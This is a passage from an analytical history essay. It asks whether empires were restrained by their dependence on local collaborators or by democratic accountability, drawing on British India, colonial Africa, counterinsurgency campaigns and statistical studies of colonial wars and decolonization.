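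Local rulers could also come to depend on the empire. Once the Nizam of Hyderabad depended on the British troops he had demanded, the British used them to control him, and treaties of 1798 and 1800 made him a subordinate ally.

### What the British conceded after 1857

The rising of 1857 came closer than any other to a mass refusal by soldiers under British command. In the Bengal Army, the largest of the three Indian armies, most infantry regiments mutinied or were disarmed by nervous British officers. The mutineers nearly broke British power in the north, but the British could still find Indians willing to fight for them. The Madras and Bombay armies mostly stayed obedient, and Sikh and Gurkha troops helped the British retake Delhi.

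In a proclamation of November 1858, Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' treaties, seek no more territory and leave Indian religions alone. The government also stopped annexing states whose rulers died without a natural heir. Its treatment of the great landlords of Awadh is even stronger evidence that need restrained it. Many of them had joined the rising, and in March 1858 the governor-general confiscated most of their land. He then gave most of it back to those who submitted, because he could see no better way to control the countryside. The landlords had no support among British voters and had just fought Britain, so neither sympathy nor accountability explains the concession well. In 1877, at the ceremony proclaiming Victoria empress of India, the British ranked the princes partly by their acts of loyalty.

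Other changes that followed the rising had older causes. The proclamation promised to admit Indians to public office whatever their race or creed, but Parliament had already made much the same promise in 1833. Britain also gave up little by making the promise, since the Indian Civil Service still had few Indian members in 1900. The rising probably determined when Parliament ended the East India Company's rule, in 1858, but Parliament had been tightening its control over the Company since an act of 1784 that grew out of the same concerns as Burke's campaign.

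The soldiers who had refused to serve gained the least. The British executed many of them, tying some to the mouths of cannon. An official commission then recommended one British soldier for every two Indians in Bengal and one for every three elsewhere. The army kept most of the artillery in British hands and shifted its recruiting towards the Punjab and Nepal, whose men had helped to put down the rising. In the model's terms, the government responded to a dangerous strike by lowering r and k, so that the next strike would win less. It replaced the sepoys but conciliated princes and landlords, whom it could not replace.

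### Elections as a way to find partners

Civilians could also refuse to cooperate, and in India they did so on a very large scale. Darwin writes that British officials needed the cooperation of educated Indian elites almost everywhere, and that these elites had won limited forms of representation before 1914. In 1919 the British went much further and let elected ministers run much of the provinces' internal administration, though not finance or security.

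In Robinson's theory, an empire would end if local people stopped working with it. Mohandas Gandhi tried to persuade Indians to do this in his "non-cooperation" campaign of the early 1920s. The campaign failed to bring down the system of government created by the 1919 reforms. Many Indian politicians saw some advantage in working within that system, for their class, their religious community or themselves. The reforms came before the mass campaign, so the campaign cannot have caused them, although fear of something like it may have.

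In 1937 the British gave elected ministers full control of India's provincial governments. This was a huge concession by the usual measures, but many leaders of the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, thought it might delay independence. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, called the underlying law a "charter for slavery" and tried to get the party to boycott the elections. His worry was reasonable because elected office gave ambitious Indians something to win inside the empire and set them competing with each other, while the British kept the power to overrule them. Concessions like this increase the number of local people willing to work with the empire, so they can prolong its rule even when they appear to weaken it.

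### 1946

On 18 February 1946, Royal Indian Navy sailors at a signals school in Bombay went on strike over bad food, poor pay and a commanding officer who racially abused them. Within days the mutiny had spread to more than seventy ships and perhaps 20,000 men. Workers in Bombay struck in sympathy, and over 200 people died when troops and police fired on the crowds. The sailors surrendered on 23 February, after leaders of both the Congress and the Muslim League urged them to. India became independent eighteen months later.

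The mutiny may have hurried along the talks on India's constitutional future, but it did not start them. The British government announced on 19 February, the day after the strike began, that it would send three cabinet ministers to negotiate, but the cabinet had made that decision in January.

But worry about the armed forces had begun earlier and had already led to one clear concession. During the war, some Indian prisoners of the Japanese had joined the Indian National Army, which fought against Britain. In late 1945 a court martial sentenced three of its officers to transportation for life, and protests spread across India. In January 1946 the commander-in-chief, Claude Auchinleck, remitted the sentences, explaining to his senior officers that carrying them out would probably have set off a mutiny in the army. He had the power to enforce the sentences, and the need for Indian soldiers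 was one of his stated reasons for not doing so.

Writers who credit the armed forces with India's independence often quote a remark attributed to Clement Attlee, Britain's prime minister at independence. An Indian judge recalled Attlee saying, on a visit to Calcutta in 1956, that Britain left mainly because of the Indian National Army and the naval mutiny. The judge wrote this down about twenty years after the conversation, so it is weak evidence for such a large claim.

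Britain also had other reasons to leave India. Attlee's Labour Party, which had long favoured Indian self-government, had just won a general election. India had once been in debt to Britain, but the war left Britain owing India more than £1 billion, so the colony was worth less to it. In the model's terms, V had fallen and k had risen, and either change would have made staying harder to justify. Darwin reports that historians still disagree over whether nationalist resistance, domestic politics in the imperial powers or world politics best explains the end of empires. He finds it most plausible that the three kept triggering one another.

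### People under the intermediary

The bargain Robinson described was mostly between elites. In *Citizen and Subject* (1996), the political scientist Mahmood Mamdani described its effect on everyone else in rural Africa as "decentralized despotism". Under colonial rule a chief could often make rules, judge disputes, raise taxes, call up labour and punish those who disobeyed. Before colonial rule, elders and councils had limited many chiefs, and unhappy followers could move away. A chief backed by a colonial army had less to fear from any of them. By this account, the empire's dependence on chiefs restrained how it treated them, but also weakened the limits on how they treated peasants.

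According to the blog essay *Did Colonialism Help or Hinder African Patriarchs?*, colonial officials relied on senior men whose position rested on control over women's labour and marriage payments. When wives, slaves and people pledged as security for debts began escaping to mines, markets and railway camps, the senior men protested. Officials compromised by upholding husbands' control over their wives' work and fathers' claims to payment for their daughters. Respect for local custom is a common form of imperial restraint, but here it harmed women. Some women still used the new opportunities to their own advantage.

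Armed intermediaries could be worse than chiefs. Alexander Keese, another contributor to the volume that Bührer and colleagues edited, compared the "native guards" who policed the countryside and rounded up forced labour in British, French and Portuguese Africa between 1918 and 1959. They often served far from home on low pay, under superiors who despised them, and many extorted what they wanted from villagers. The authorities needed them but never fully controlled them. Bührer and colleagues add that empires sometimes preferred local troops for "dirty work", including violence against civilians. Dependence on these soldiers may have made an empire treat them more carefully, but it did not protect the people they attacked.

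Settlers could be the most dangerous partners. Robinson called the white colonist the "ideal, prefabricated collaborator" because he arrived already sharing the empire's language and interests, but critics have found settlers much less cooperative. During the Napoleonic Wars, the planters of French Martinique bribed the governor to ignore orders from Paris, and would rather have seen the British take the island than lose money. In German South West Africa, settlers robbed and killed Africans and rarely faced prosecution, because the colonial state was weak and gave them special status. Their violence helped drive the Herero to revolt. An empire that depends on settlers may have to let them treat everyone else as they like.

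Ordinary people could also refuse to cooperate, which limits Mamdani's objection. In late 1929 thousands of women in south-eastern Nigeria, who feared that the government was about to tax them, attacked native courts and demanded that warrant chiefs give up their caps of office. Troops and police shot dead about fifty of them. The government then replaced the warrant chiefs with councils closer to local practice. A chief whom nobody obeyed was no use to the British, so the women had some of the leverage that Robinson attributed to elites, though they had to risk being shot to use it.

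### When the need passes

A ruler who makes a concession only to keep power has no reason to maintain it once he can keep power without it. He can also hold back a great deal from the start, as Britain did in Egypt. After a violent uprising in 1919 and two years of non-cooperation by the country's leading politicians, Britain declared Egypt independent. But it kept control of the Suez Canal, required Egyptian foreign policy to conform to its own and stationed a garrison in the middle of Cairo. Darwin writes that as late as 1935 the British high commissioner warned the king that he would lose his throne if he appointed an unfriendly government, and the king accepted this.

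Concessions sometimes grew instead. The British made Faisal, a prince from Mecca, king of Iraq in 1921, partly because he had no following there and so would need them. But he learned to use his position between the British and his subjects, and the easy partnership the British had expected became a struggle for power. He was hard to replace because the British had installed him themselves and could not remove him without embarrassment.

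Britain's promises of 1858 protected the thrones of India's princes only as long as the British needed allies. In 1947 the departing British announced that their treaties with the princes would lapse, and the last viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, pressed the princes to join India or Pakistan. The Nizam of Hyderabad, whose family had been allied with Britain for about a century and a half, tried to stay independent. Indian troops took over his state in September 1948, and Britain did not intervene.

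## Other explanations, and how to tell the causes apart

An empire might appear restrained for reasons unrelated to its voters' values or its need for workers. It might lack the means to do more harm, or its rulers might fear a revolt or a rival power's reaction. Its officials might also do the harm and hide it. A third position holds that weakness, fear and concealment explain most of the apparent restraint of empires.

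### The sceptical case

A colony may look mild in the records only because its government was too weak to do more harm. If so, harm should rise when the government gains better means of force, as it did in Iraq in the 1920s. Britain already had universal male suffrage when aircraft gave it a cheap way to punish villages that its soldiers could not easily reach. The Royal Air Force bombed them, sometimes over unpaid taxes.

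Fear of revolt is harder to separate from material dependence, because revolt is one of the risks of forcing people to work. But a government can fear people whose work it does not need, and leave them alone because fighting them would be expensive. Fear can also make a government more violent, as when the British executed sepoys after 1857 to deter others.

The fear that a rival state will exploit unrest to take over a territory is central to Scarinzi's (2017) model of colonial wars in *Explaining the Level of Civilian Targeting in Counterinsurgency Campaigns Abroad*. The model also considers whether the government backed a local group that wanted to dispossess the rebels' people. On his account, neither was true of Britain in Cyprus in the late 1950s, and the violence there was moderate. It was high in Kenya, where Britain backed the settlers, and in Algeria, where France feared outside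 interference. Germany both feared a rival and backed settlers in South West Africa, and it turned to extermination.

In Scarinzi's model, a feared rival usually makes extermination more likely, because the government wants a total victory that leaves the rival no opening to exploit. A government that sees no outside threat has a reason to avoid extermination, since an atrocity might bring another state into the war. But Scarinzi tests each of the four types of war on only one case, so some other difference among the four wars could explain the results just as well.

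Concealment is the hardest part of the sceptical case to answer, because historians can count only recorded harm. In Aden in the mid-1960s, a British interrogation unit faced accusations of torture, and an official inquiry reached damning conclusions. According to *The Myth of British Minimum Force in Counterinsurgency Campaigns during Decolonisation (1945–1970)* (Reis, 2011), the top British official there still insisted that nothing should hamper the interrogation centre, because the government had no other way to learn what the terrorists intended. In 2011, after elderly Kenyans had sued over their treatment in detention, the Foreign Office admitted that it had kept thousands of colonial files out of the public archives. Officials had burned other files before independence.

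### Did the British army use minimum force?

Historians have debated much of this by arguing about "minimum force", a British army principle that came from the law on riots. From the early nineteenth century, an officer who helped the civil authorities put down unrest in Britain had to use no more force than necessary, and he could stand trial for misjudging how much that was. General Napier complained in 1837 that a court martial might have him shot for using too little force and a jury might have him hanged for using too much.

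The historian Thomas Mockaitis argued that the principle of minimum force guided every major British campaign against insurgents after 1919, and he contrasted it with French brutality in Algeria. Rod Thornton, another defender of this view, traced the principle back further. Some of what British officers wrote supports them. Charles Gwynn, author of a well-known book on imperial policing, told officers to use the minimum force the situation demanded and warned that drastic punishments would win sympathy for the rebels.

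Kenya is the hardest case for the defenders. Between 1952 and 1960 Britain suppressed the Mau Mau rising, whose fighters came mostly from the Kikuyu people. Caroline Elkins, in *Imperial Reckoning* (2005), and David Anderson, in *Histories of the Hanged* (2005), documented the campaign's violence in detail. Mockaitis acknowledged abuses but called them untypical and blamed mostly local militias. Scarinzi also attributes most of the atrocities to the police, the civil administration and the Home Guard, a force of Africans loyal to the government. This argument defends the army better than it defends Britain, because the colonial government had organised and armed the Home Guard.

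Huw Bennett argued that the army's harsh measures in Kenya were a deliberate strategy, not a breakdown of discipline, and rejected the view that the army was merely caught up in other people's violence. In *Minimum force in British counterinsurgency* (2010), he also criticised the defenders' methods and called for more work from primary sources. The historian David French, who wrote a study of British campaigns between 1945 and 1967, praised Bennett's book on Kenya for showing how the army used coercion "to cow the civil population into capitulation".

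Reis looked for the principle of minimum force in the British army's manuals. Between 1945 and 1970 Britain issued three on counterinsurgency, or fighting guerrillas and their supporters, one for Malaya, one for Kenya and one, in 1970, for general use. None of them mentions minimum force. The Malayan emergency regulations let soldiers shoot without warning in war areas, and shoot captured insurgents to stop them escaping, which Reis calls a potential blank cheque for summary executions. In Kenya the authorities had a revised booklet on civil disturbances ready when the uprising began, but the military objected to publishing it because it would confuse the troops. The commander there, General George Erskine, reported that soldiers had to use minimum force only in areas marginal to the fighting, and could operate on "a straightforward war basis" in the "prohibited areas".

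Colonel Julian Paget, a leading figure in the Aden campaign, wrote in 1967 that minimum force did not apply against insurgents. The same distinction appears in an internal army note of 1972. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the possible reply that manuals leave out what every soldier already knows.

Reis therefore makes the stronger argument about doctrine. His evidence about conduct is thinner, because he infers much of it from what the manuals omit. He also grants that British doctrine distinguished to some extent between fighters and civilians. The second edition of the Malayan manual warned soldiers not to get confessions by threats or treat a cleared area as a free shooting zone.

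Even if the defenders are right, the principle is weak evidence for liberal values. Gwynn's reason for avoiding drastic punishment was practical. Sir Robert Thompson, who wrote the classic account of the Malayan campaign, also thought that atrocities would lose the government popular support. Officers with such reasons hold back because they need people's cooperation.

If the critics are right, the army had no principle of restraint, but Parliament or the cabinet might still have restrained it. Officers could expect a British jury to take an interest if they killed British rioters, and had much less to fear if they killed Kenyans. This is consistent with accountability mainly protecting people who can vote and sit on juries. But Mau Mau fighters were also armed and organised in a way that most rioters were not, which could also explain the difference in treatment.

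### Why a bare comparison misleads

Larger comparisons have the same problem. A confounder is a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, which can make them look causally linked. Weakness is a confounder for material dependence, because a weak colonial state has to rely on local chiefs and also can't do much harm. If a historian finds that dependent governments were milder, the reason may be their weakness rather than their dependence.

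Confounders can also hide a real effect. An empire that fears a rival needs more local recruits and, if Scarinzi is right, also fights more brutally. Dependence might still be restraining it, but a historian would see an empire that relied heavily on its subjects and treated them harshly.

Wealth, period and type of colony all confound comparisons between democratic and autocratic empires. Britain and France were richer than Portugal, and a rich country can buy what a poor one extracts by forced labour. Wealth probably also helps democracy to survive. The franchise widened in the same decades that newspapers became cheap and governments signed treaties on the laws of war. Russia ruled mostly neighbouring lands, while Britain sent millions of settlers overseas.

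According to Scarinzi, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft found that democracies deliberately targeted civilians in 15 percent of their wars and other states in 21 percent. Scarinzi thinks this gap is too small to show that democracy restrains anyone. The gap could also arise if democracy had no effect but guerrilla wars made up a smaller share of democracies' wars. Suppose, with invented figures, that every state targets civilians in 30 percent of its guerrilla wars and 10 percent of its other wars. If guerrilla wars are 25 percent of democracies' wars and 55 percent of other states' wars, democracies will target civilians in 15 percent of their wars and other states in 21 percent.

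Historians can try to separate the causes by comparing similar wars, and colonies of similar date and wealth, but there were too few modern empires to match them on everything at once. Matching can also remove part of the effect being measured. If taxpaying voters pushed a government towards indirect rule, and indirect rule was milder, a comparison limited to indirectly ruled colonies would miss one way democracy restrained the empire.

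The empires also influenced each other, so Portugal was a poor example of an autocracy free from democratic pressure. It was a dictatorship when it fought rebels in Africa in the 1960s and early 1970s, but it belonged to the Western alliance and wanted to avoid criticism from its main allies, most of which were democracies. According to its official doctrine, opinion abroad was making brutal repression harder. Reis finds this doctrine so similar to that of Britain and France that the type of regime seems "largely irrelevant". All three armies tried to win over civilians, and all three allowed very harsh measures. Because Portugal faced pressure from democracies, this similarity is weaker evidence against the democratic explanation than it would otherwise be.

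Records cause a different kind of error, because they distort how the outcome is measured. A democracy might kill 100 people and its newspapers and inquiries record 60 of the deaths, while an autocracy might kill 150 and its censors allow 45 to be recorded. A historian who had only the records would think the democracy was crueller.

Democracies also differed in how much of their colonial violence they exposed. Reis asks why French abuses became better known than British ones. French abuses may have been more common. The fighting was more intense, and by one set of figures he cites, the combatant death rate in Algeria was about six times that in Malaya. But French officers also openly defended brutal methods and French intellectuals openly attacked them, while the mainstream British press was less willing to denounce British violence. Death tolls can also be very uncertain. Reis reports estimates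 of the insurgents and suspects killed in Kenya that range from 11,000 to the hundreds of thousands.

### The missing cell

Suppose a historian solved all these problems and could reliably score each kind of empire from 0 to 100 for the harm it did. The scores below are invented.

| | Subjects needed | Subjects not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 50 | 80 |
| Democracy | 20 | ? |

In an autocracy, needing the subjects lowers the score by 30. Where an empire needs its subjects, democracy lowers it by another 30. Dependence and democracy both seem to be real causes, but we cannot tell from the three known scores how a democracy treats people it does not need.

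| Assumption | Score for a democracy without need | Gap between autocracy and democracy without need |
|---|---|---|
| The two causes simply add | 50 | 30 |
| Democratic pressure works only when subjects have leverage | 80 | 0 |
| Democratic restraint needs no help | 20 | 60 |

If democratic voters and the empire's need for the colony each reduce harm by 30 points regardless of the other, their effects add. Democratic pressure might instead work only when the colony has leverage, because voters hear about a colony when its dockers stop loading ships and otherwise forget about it. In that case, democratic and undemocratic empires both score 80 when they don't need the colony, so democracy alone gives it no protection. The most hopeful assumption is that voters will defend people who can do nothing for them, in which case a democracy scores 20 with or without need.

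A little algebra shows why the known scores cannot settle the matter. Let D be 1 for a democracy and 0 for an autocracy, and let N be 1 if the empire needs its subjects and 0 if it does not. The harm is then

H = 80 − 30N − bD − cND

where b is the reduction that democracy achieves by itself and c is the further reduction when democracy and need occur together. For a democracy that needs its subjects, H is 20, so b + c must equal 30. The gap once need has gone is b alone, and the known scores give only the sum. In the table, b is 30, 0 or 60, and c is correspondingly 0, 30 or −30. Statisticians call c the interaction between the two causes.

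On a settler frontier, the voters themselves may want the land. In that case b could be negative, meaning that the democracy does more harm than the autocracy.

The meaning of "simply add" also depends on the scale. Democracy takes 30 points off a score of 50, a cut of 60 percent. The missing score is 50 if democracy always takes off 30 points, but 32 if it always cuts harm by 60 percent. Historians who call the two causes independent therefore have to say whether they mean that each cause reduces harm by a fixed amount or by a fixed proportion.

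### Designs that separate the causes

One way to isolate a cause is to find a colony where it changed while little else did. In 1908, for example, Belgium took over the Congo from its king, Leopold II, who had ruled it as his own possession. The Belgian parliament gained control of the colony, which still depended on African labour.

Before-and-after comparisons are weak mainly because something else usually changed too. Parliaments also tend to step in after a scandal, when abuses are at their worst and might have eased anyway. Comparing the colony with a similar one that had no reform helps correct for this. If harm falls from 70 to 40 in the reformed colony and from 70 to 55 in its neighbour over the same years, the reform plausibly accounts for only 15 of the 30 points. Even that estimate assumes that harm would have changed by the same amount in both colonies without the reform.

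Another design compares matched colonies of one empire, which keeps the parliament, the voters and the army the same. Scarinzi compares Kenya and Cyprus, where Britain fought insurgents at the same time, and reports that the British used torture, indiscriminate shootings and mass deportations in Kenya but avoided them in Cyprus. Germany also fought two African risings in the same years. It announced an aim of extermination in South West Africa but never did so in East Africa, although it killed indiscriminately there. A metropole's form of government cannot by itself explain such differences between its colonies.

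No two colonies really match. Kenya had white settlers who wanted to keep African land, and Cyprus did not differ only in that respect. Most Cypriots were of Greek descent, and Greece took their case to the United Nations, so British ministers probably felt more closely watched over Cyprus. The same parliament can hold officials to account more closely in one colony than in another. Scarinzi's contrast between Kenya and Cyprus may also be too sharp, since Britain paid £1 million in 2019 to settle claims by 33 Cypriots who said they had been tortured, though it did not admit liability. Because this design holds democracy constant, it is better suited to measuring the effect of need than the effect of democracy.

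Historians can also trace a single decision through minutes, letters and telegrams to find out what the people who made it knew, what they feared and which alternatives they rejected. Early in the Kenyan campaign, the government evicted large numbers of civilians and left them to go hungry. Scarinzi reports that the governor, Sir Evelyn Baring, knew this would drive them towards the rebels and went ahead anyway. That rules out ignorance as the explanation, and it counts against the idea that governments hold back whenever violence would be self-defeating.

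Officials' statements about their motives are harder to use, because they may have been chosen to persuade a particular audience. A minister who wants to keep a workforce alive may tell Parliament that he is acting out of humanity, while a missionary who wants to save lives may tell the governor that massacres are ruining the labour supply. Leutwein may have called the destruction of the Herero an economic mistake because he believed it, or because he thought that argument was the most likely to work in Berlin.

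Memoirs are worse evidence, since their authors have had time to reshape the story. David Galula, a French officer who wrote an influential account of his service in Algeria, dismissed reports of torture there as "90 percent nonsense". Scarinzi points out that Galula described the rebels' massacre of more than a hundred civilians at El Halia but left out the French reprisals, which killed at least 1,200 people in a few days.

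Comparing what the same official told different audiences helps to tell the causes apart, as does looking for cases where principle and interest favored opposite decisions. Private papers written at the time are usually more reliable than speeches, but the officials who burned colonial files presumably also had some influence over which private papers survived.

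## Whether democracies fought and left their colonies differently from autocracies

Political scientists have used records of wars to compare democracies with other states, because nobody can reliably score all the harm an empire did. MacDonald collected 193 cases of a state fighting a colonial war between 1816 and 2003. In each war, a European state or another great power fought people outside Europe who did not count as a sovereign state, and at least a thousand people died. In about 47 percent of the cases, the colonial power was a consolidated democracy, with a score of at least 7 on Polity, an index of political institutions that runs from −10 to 10.

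### How MacDonald coded harm

His main measure is a yes-or-no variable for civilian victimization, coded yes if a state's forces made widespread and systematic use of massacre, starvation, indiscriminate bombardment or forced relocation. According to *Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars*, the appendix to his article, he also counted village burning and collective punishments such as fines, embargoes and curfews. He based his coding on what commanders allowed in the field, regardless of what ministers had announced at home.

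In Natal in 1906, for example, Zulu chiefdoms rose against a new poll tax. The colonial militia burned more than 7,000 huts in one district and left 30,000 people homeless, and its commander wrote that he had to destroy the rebels' villages and food supplies. MacDonald coded this as a yes. But perhaps three or four thousand Africans died, so the case fell below his threshold of 50,000 noncombatant deaths for a "mass killing".

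The gap between colonial and interstate wars, 76 percent against 31, may be smaller than it looks. The interstate figure comes from the political scientist Alexander Downes, who did not list village burning or collective fines as forms of victimization. Downes also examined 84 colonial wars and found that the colonial power had targeted civilians in only 29 percent of them. MacDonald attributes his higher figure to a longer list of wars and newer research on cases such as the Arab revolt of 1936, but his wider definition of victimization probably contributed. On a four-point scale of how badly armies treated civilians, twentieth-century colonial wars average 3.5 and interstate wars 3.0.

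Colonial wars did not become gentler as the vote spread. States targeted civilians in 69 percent of them in the nineteenth century and 87 percent in the twentieth. In the appendix's list of cases, Britain targeted civilians in 17 of the 36 wars that began before the franchise reform of 1884 and in 27 of the 38 that began afterwards. But the wars had also changed, and 84 percent of those after 1917 were guerrilla wars. Later wars probably left better records too. When MacDonald allowed for the type of war, colonial wars after 1917 looked milder if anything, though the difference was not statistically significant.

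### What made harm more likely

MacDonald estimated how the probability of civilian victimization changes when one feature of a war changes and the rest stay the same. The figures for democracy below are calculated from the coefficients in his appendix.

| Change | From (percent) | To (percent) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settler colony instead of direct rule | 19 | 81 | 61 |
| Indirect rule instead of direct rule | 19 | 53 | 34 |
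| Enemy seen as racially different | 33 | 79 | 46 |
| Guerrilla enemy instead of a conventional one | 79 | 97 | 18 |
| Democratic colonial power instead of an undemocratic one | 19 | 20 | 1 to 2 |

Settlers, who often wanted the land and served in the militias, made the largest difference, but the differences are not directly comparable because they have different starting points. Guerrilla tactics add 18 percentage points in a war where victimization is already 79 percent likely. In a conquest under direct rule, where the starting figure is 19 percent, the same coefficient would add about 45 points, raising the probability to about 64 percent. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval for settler colonies of 63 to 99 percent.

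MacDonald included democracy only as a control variable, holding it constant while he studied the other causes. Its coefficient is 0.094 in log odds, with a standard error of 0.41, so democracy multiplies the odds of victimization by about 1.1, but the uncertainty is much larger than the estimate. If an autocracy's probability of victimization is 19 percent, a democracy's could plausibly be anything from 10 to 36 percent, which rules out an effect as large as that of settlers but not a near halving or doubling of the risk.

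Democracy still made no detectable difference when MacDonald stopped controlling for military professionalism, which he measured by spending per soldier. That control could have hidden democracy's effect, because democracies tended to spend more per soldier and a better-paid army may have been one of the ways in which democracy restrained violence. He also found no detectable difference when he used another index of democracy, or when he let its effect change after 1917 or 1945.

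A yes-or-no measure can also miss differences in scale. The worst cases were mass killings, which democracies committed in about 7 percent of their wars, compared with 18 percent for other states. By the usual standards, democracies committed six of the 24 mass killings on the list: one by the United States in the Philippines, one by the Netherlands in Indonesia after 1945, and four by France, in Indochina, Madagascar, Algeria and Cameroon. The comparison has no controls, so the gap could exist because democracies were richer or fought smaller wars.

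Democracies also differed from one another. By MacDonald's count, France committed mass killings in four of its seven colonial wars after 1945, and Britain in none of its eight. The British figure depends on how Kenya is classified. One demographer estimated between 30,000 and 60,000 excess deaths there, but MacDonald did not count it as a mass killing because he required clear evidence of more than 50,000.

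In the British wars that contribute to the racial difference, officials applied the limits on war selectively. During the Boer War of 1899–1902, the British cabinet prohibited expanding bullets, and the army charged three officers with murdering Boer prisoners and civilians. Four years after it ended, the militia in Natal used such bullets against Zulus and nobody objected. In Cyprus, British officials rejected collective punishments as a "tribal method" unsuited to "a more developed people", which may help explain why they were more restrained there than in Kenya. Being white gave the Boers only limited protection, however, as thousands of Boer civilians died in British concentration camps. The estimated effect of racial difference is also fragile, because only 21 of the 193 cases involved no such difference and the effect loses statistical significance with some sets of controls.

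### Why harm was more likely under indirect rule

MacDonald found that indirect rule made victimization 34 points more likely. This fits poorly with the dependence explanation. An empire presumably needs local rulers more under indirect rule, so a simple version of the theory predicts that indirect rule is milder.

He argues that officials who were short of troops let their allies do as they liked because they needed them much more than they needed the people those allies attacked. In a war against the Ashanti in 1900, the British recruited fighters from the Ashanti's traditional enemies and stood by while these fighters murdered, raped and enslaved people. When the town of Satiru in northern Nigeria rebelled in 1906, British officials did nothing as local forces massacred its people.

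Under direct rule, officials had more control over the troops. When Muslim peasants known as Moplahs rebelled in southern India in 1921, the government sent regiments of its own army and forbade the soldiers from petty persecution of people in the places they occupied. MacDonald codes this war as a "no". The campaign was still brutal, and about seventy prisoners suffocated in a closed railway wagon.

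The data also leave out every people whose cooperation kept the peace. In a hypothetical empire, 100 districts are ruled indirectly and 100 directly. Ten of the indirectly ruled districts go to war, and the government targets civilians in eight of them. Thirty of the directly ruled districts go to war, and the government targets civilians in fifteen. A study of wars would find victimization in 80 percent of wars under indirect rule and 50 percent under direct rule, even though people in the directly ruled districts were almost twice as likely to suffer it.

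So MacDonald's result is good evidence that an empire's need for intermediaries did not protect everyone else in the colony once a war had begun, but it cannot show whether dependence made wars less common. His measure of indirect rule is also rough. He counted a British colony as indirectly ruled if customary courts handled more than half of its cases, but a government may leave cases to those courts because it is weak.

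### How often democracies fought and how many they killed

A democracy might fight as brutally as an autocracy but less often. Ravlo, Gleditsch and Dorussen (2003), in *Colonial War and the Democratic Peace*, studied how often democracies took part in colonial wars. They were defending the theory of the democratic peace, which starts from the observation that democracies rarely if ever fight each other. Critics had objected that democracies fought many wars against colonised peoples. Defenders could answer that wars are most common between a democracy and a non-democracy, so democracies would often fight colonial wars if they regarded their opponents as undemocratic.

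Ravlo and her co-authors divided the record into colonial, imperialist and postcolonial periods. They found a positive relationship between democracy and colonial war, but it disappeared when they controlled for other factors. After the Second World War, democracies fought colonial wars less often than other states. They suspect this was because Europeans had come to see non-European peoples differently, which would support the explanation based on norms. But a country that has given up its colonies also has fewer colonial wars to fight, so one still has to explain why democracies gave theirs up.

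Democratic institutions may restrain leaders less when a war is likely to bring few losses. *Democracies and War Participation*, an analysis of international wars between 1816 and 1974, supports the view that the constraint depends on the losses leaders expect. Many colonial wars killed few people from the metropole, so parliaments may have had little reason to stop them.

Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, counted the civilians whom states killed in interstate wars between 1900 and 2003. He found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000. In wars of attrition, where each side tries to wear the other down, democracies killed about as many civilians as autocracies, and perhaps more. Downes took this as some support for the idea that accountability can encourage violence, because elected leaders who fear that a long war will hurt them politically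 may attack civilians to end it. Democracies did not kill fewer civilians in more recent wars.

These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Ravlo and colleagues counted wars, MacDonald measured the share of colonial wars in which states targeted civilians, and Downes counted deaths in wars between states. Britain and the United States killed hundreds of thousands of civilians by bombing Germany and Japan. That bombing had far more to do with industrial war than with governing a colony, so Downes's result can't show that democratic empires were crueller to their subjects. It does undermine the assumption that voters and parliaments always push a government towards restraint.

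### Leaving without a war

The strongest statistical evidence for the democratic explanation comes from how empires ended. Goldsmith and He (2008), in *Letting go without a fight*, studied decolonization between 1900 and 1994 and found that democratic empires were significantly less likely to go to war with their colonies on the way to independence. Peaceful withdrawals do not appear in MacDonald's list, so democracy could have prevented wars even if it had no effect on how states fought them.

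The effect seemed to come mainly from institutions that constrained the executive, and less from mass politics and competition between parties. On this evidence, a prime minister who needed the support of a cabinet and a parliament was less likely to go to war over a colony, whether or not voters cared about its people. Whether the colony itself was democratic made no significant difference.

Goldsmith and He also found support for a material explanation, since declining empires were less likely to fight. But war was more likely when the colony was closer in power to the empire. This fits poorly with the idea that leverage wins peaceful concessions, although two evenly matched sides may each have thought they could win.

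Counting each peaceful withdrawal as a separate success for democracy may overstate the evidence, because several withdrawals can result from the same decision. Britain left more than a dozen African colonies in the decade after 1957, largely as part of one change of policy.

In *Ending Empire* (2005), the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt argued that governments found it harder to give up territory when there were many veto players, meaning people or institutions whose agreement is needed to change policy. Settlers, generals or a small party in a coalition could then block withdrawal. British governments usually had a disciplined majority in the Commons and firm control of the army, while French governments before 1958 had neither.

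Goldsmith and He's argument and Spruyt's could both be right, because a veto makes it harder to change whatever policy is already in place. A parliament that can refuse money for a new war may prevent one. If troops are already fighting, a parliament that can bring down any government that negotiates may keep the war going.

In *The Political Economy of Imperialism, Decolonization and Development* (2011), Erik Gartzke and Dominic Rohner proposed a cause that has little to do with institutions. They argued that economic development made conquest less profitable. As wages rose, soldiers and administrators became more expensive, while land and minerals became less important to advanced economies, which could buy them anyway. This might also explain Goldsmith and He's result, since rich countries were more likely to be democracies. The argument explains the general decline of empires better than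 it explains why a government left one colony and fought to keep the one next door.

Tesser, in *Rethinking the End of Empire*, points out that some colonised people first demanded equal pay across the empire, imperial citizenship or local autonomy rather than independence, and that outsiders often exaggerated how nationalist they were. The historian Frederick Cooper has shown how expensive such demands could be in French Africa. France made its African subjects citizens in 1946, and African trade unions then used the language of equality to claim the wages and benefits of French workers. By the mid-1950s, Cooper argues, officials were coming to see self-government as a way to avoid paying for equality. Liberal principle thus strengthened the material case for leaving, because it had made the colonies more expensive to keep.

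### Britain and Portugal

The comparison between Britain and Portugal looks like good evidence for the democratic explanation. Britain gave up most of its empire between 1947 and the mid-1960s. It fought several colonial wars in that period, but it was usually willing to hand over power to a successor government. The Portuguese dictatorship renamed its colonies overseas provinces in 1951, and from 1961 it fought to keep Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique.

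More than 8,000 Portuguese soldiers died in these wars, but voters could not remove the government that had sent them. Censors controlled what people read about the fighting. A priest's report that Portuguese forces had massacred villagers at Wiriyamu in Mozambique appeared in *The Times* of London in 1973. MacDonald records civilian victimization in all three wars and mass killing in Angola and Mozambique. In Guinea-Bissau, officials endorsed using napalm on villages to starve the rebels.

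But Portugal was also poorer. Britain could expect to keep trading with its former colonies, while Portugal had reason to fear that richer countries would take over its markets. Angola also had several hundred thousand Portuguese settlers by the early 1970s. Any of these differences might have made a Portuguese democracy reluctant to leave.

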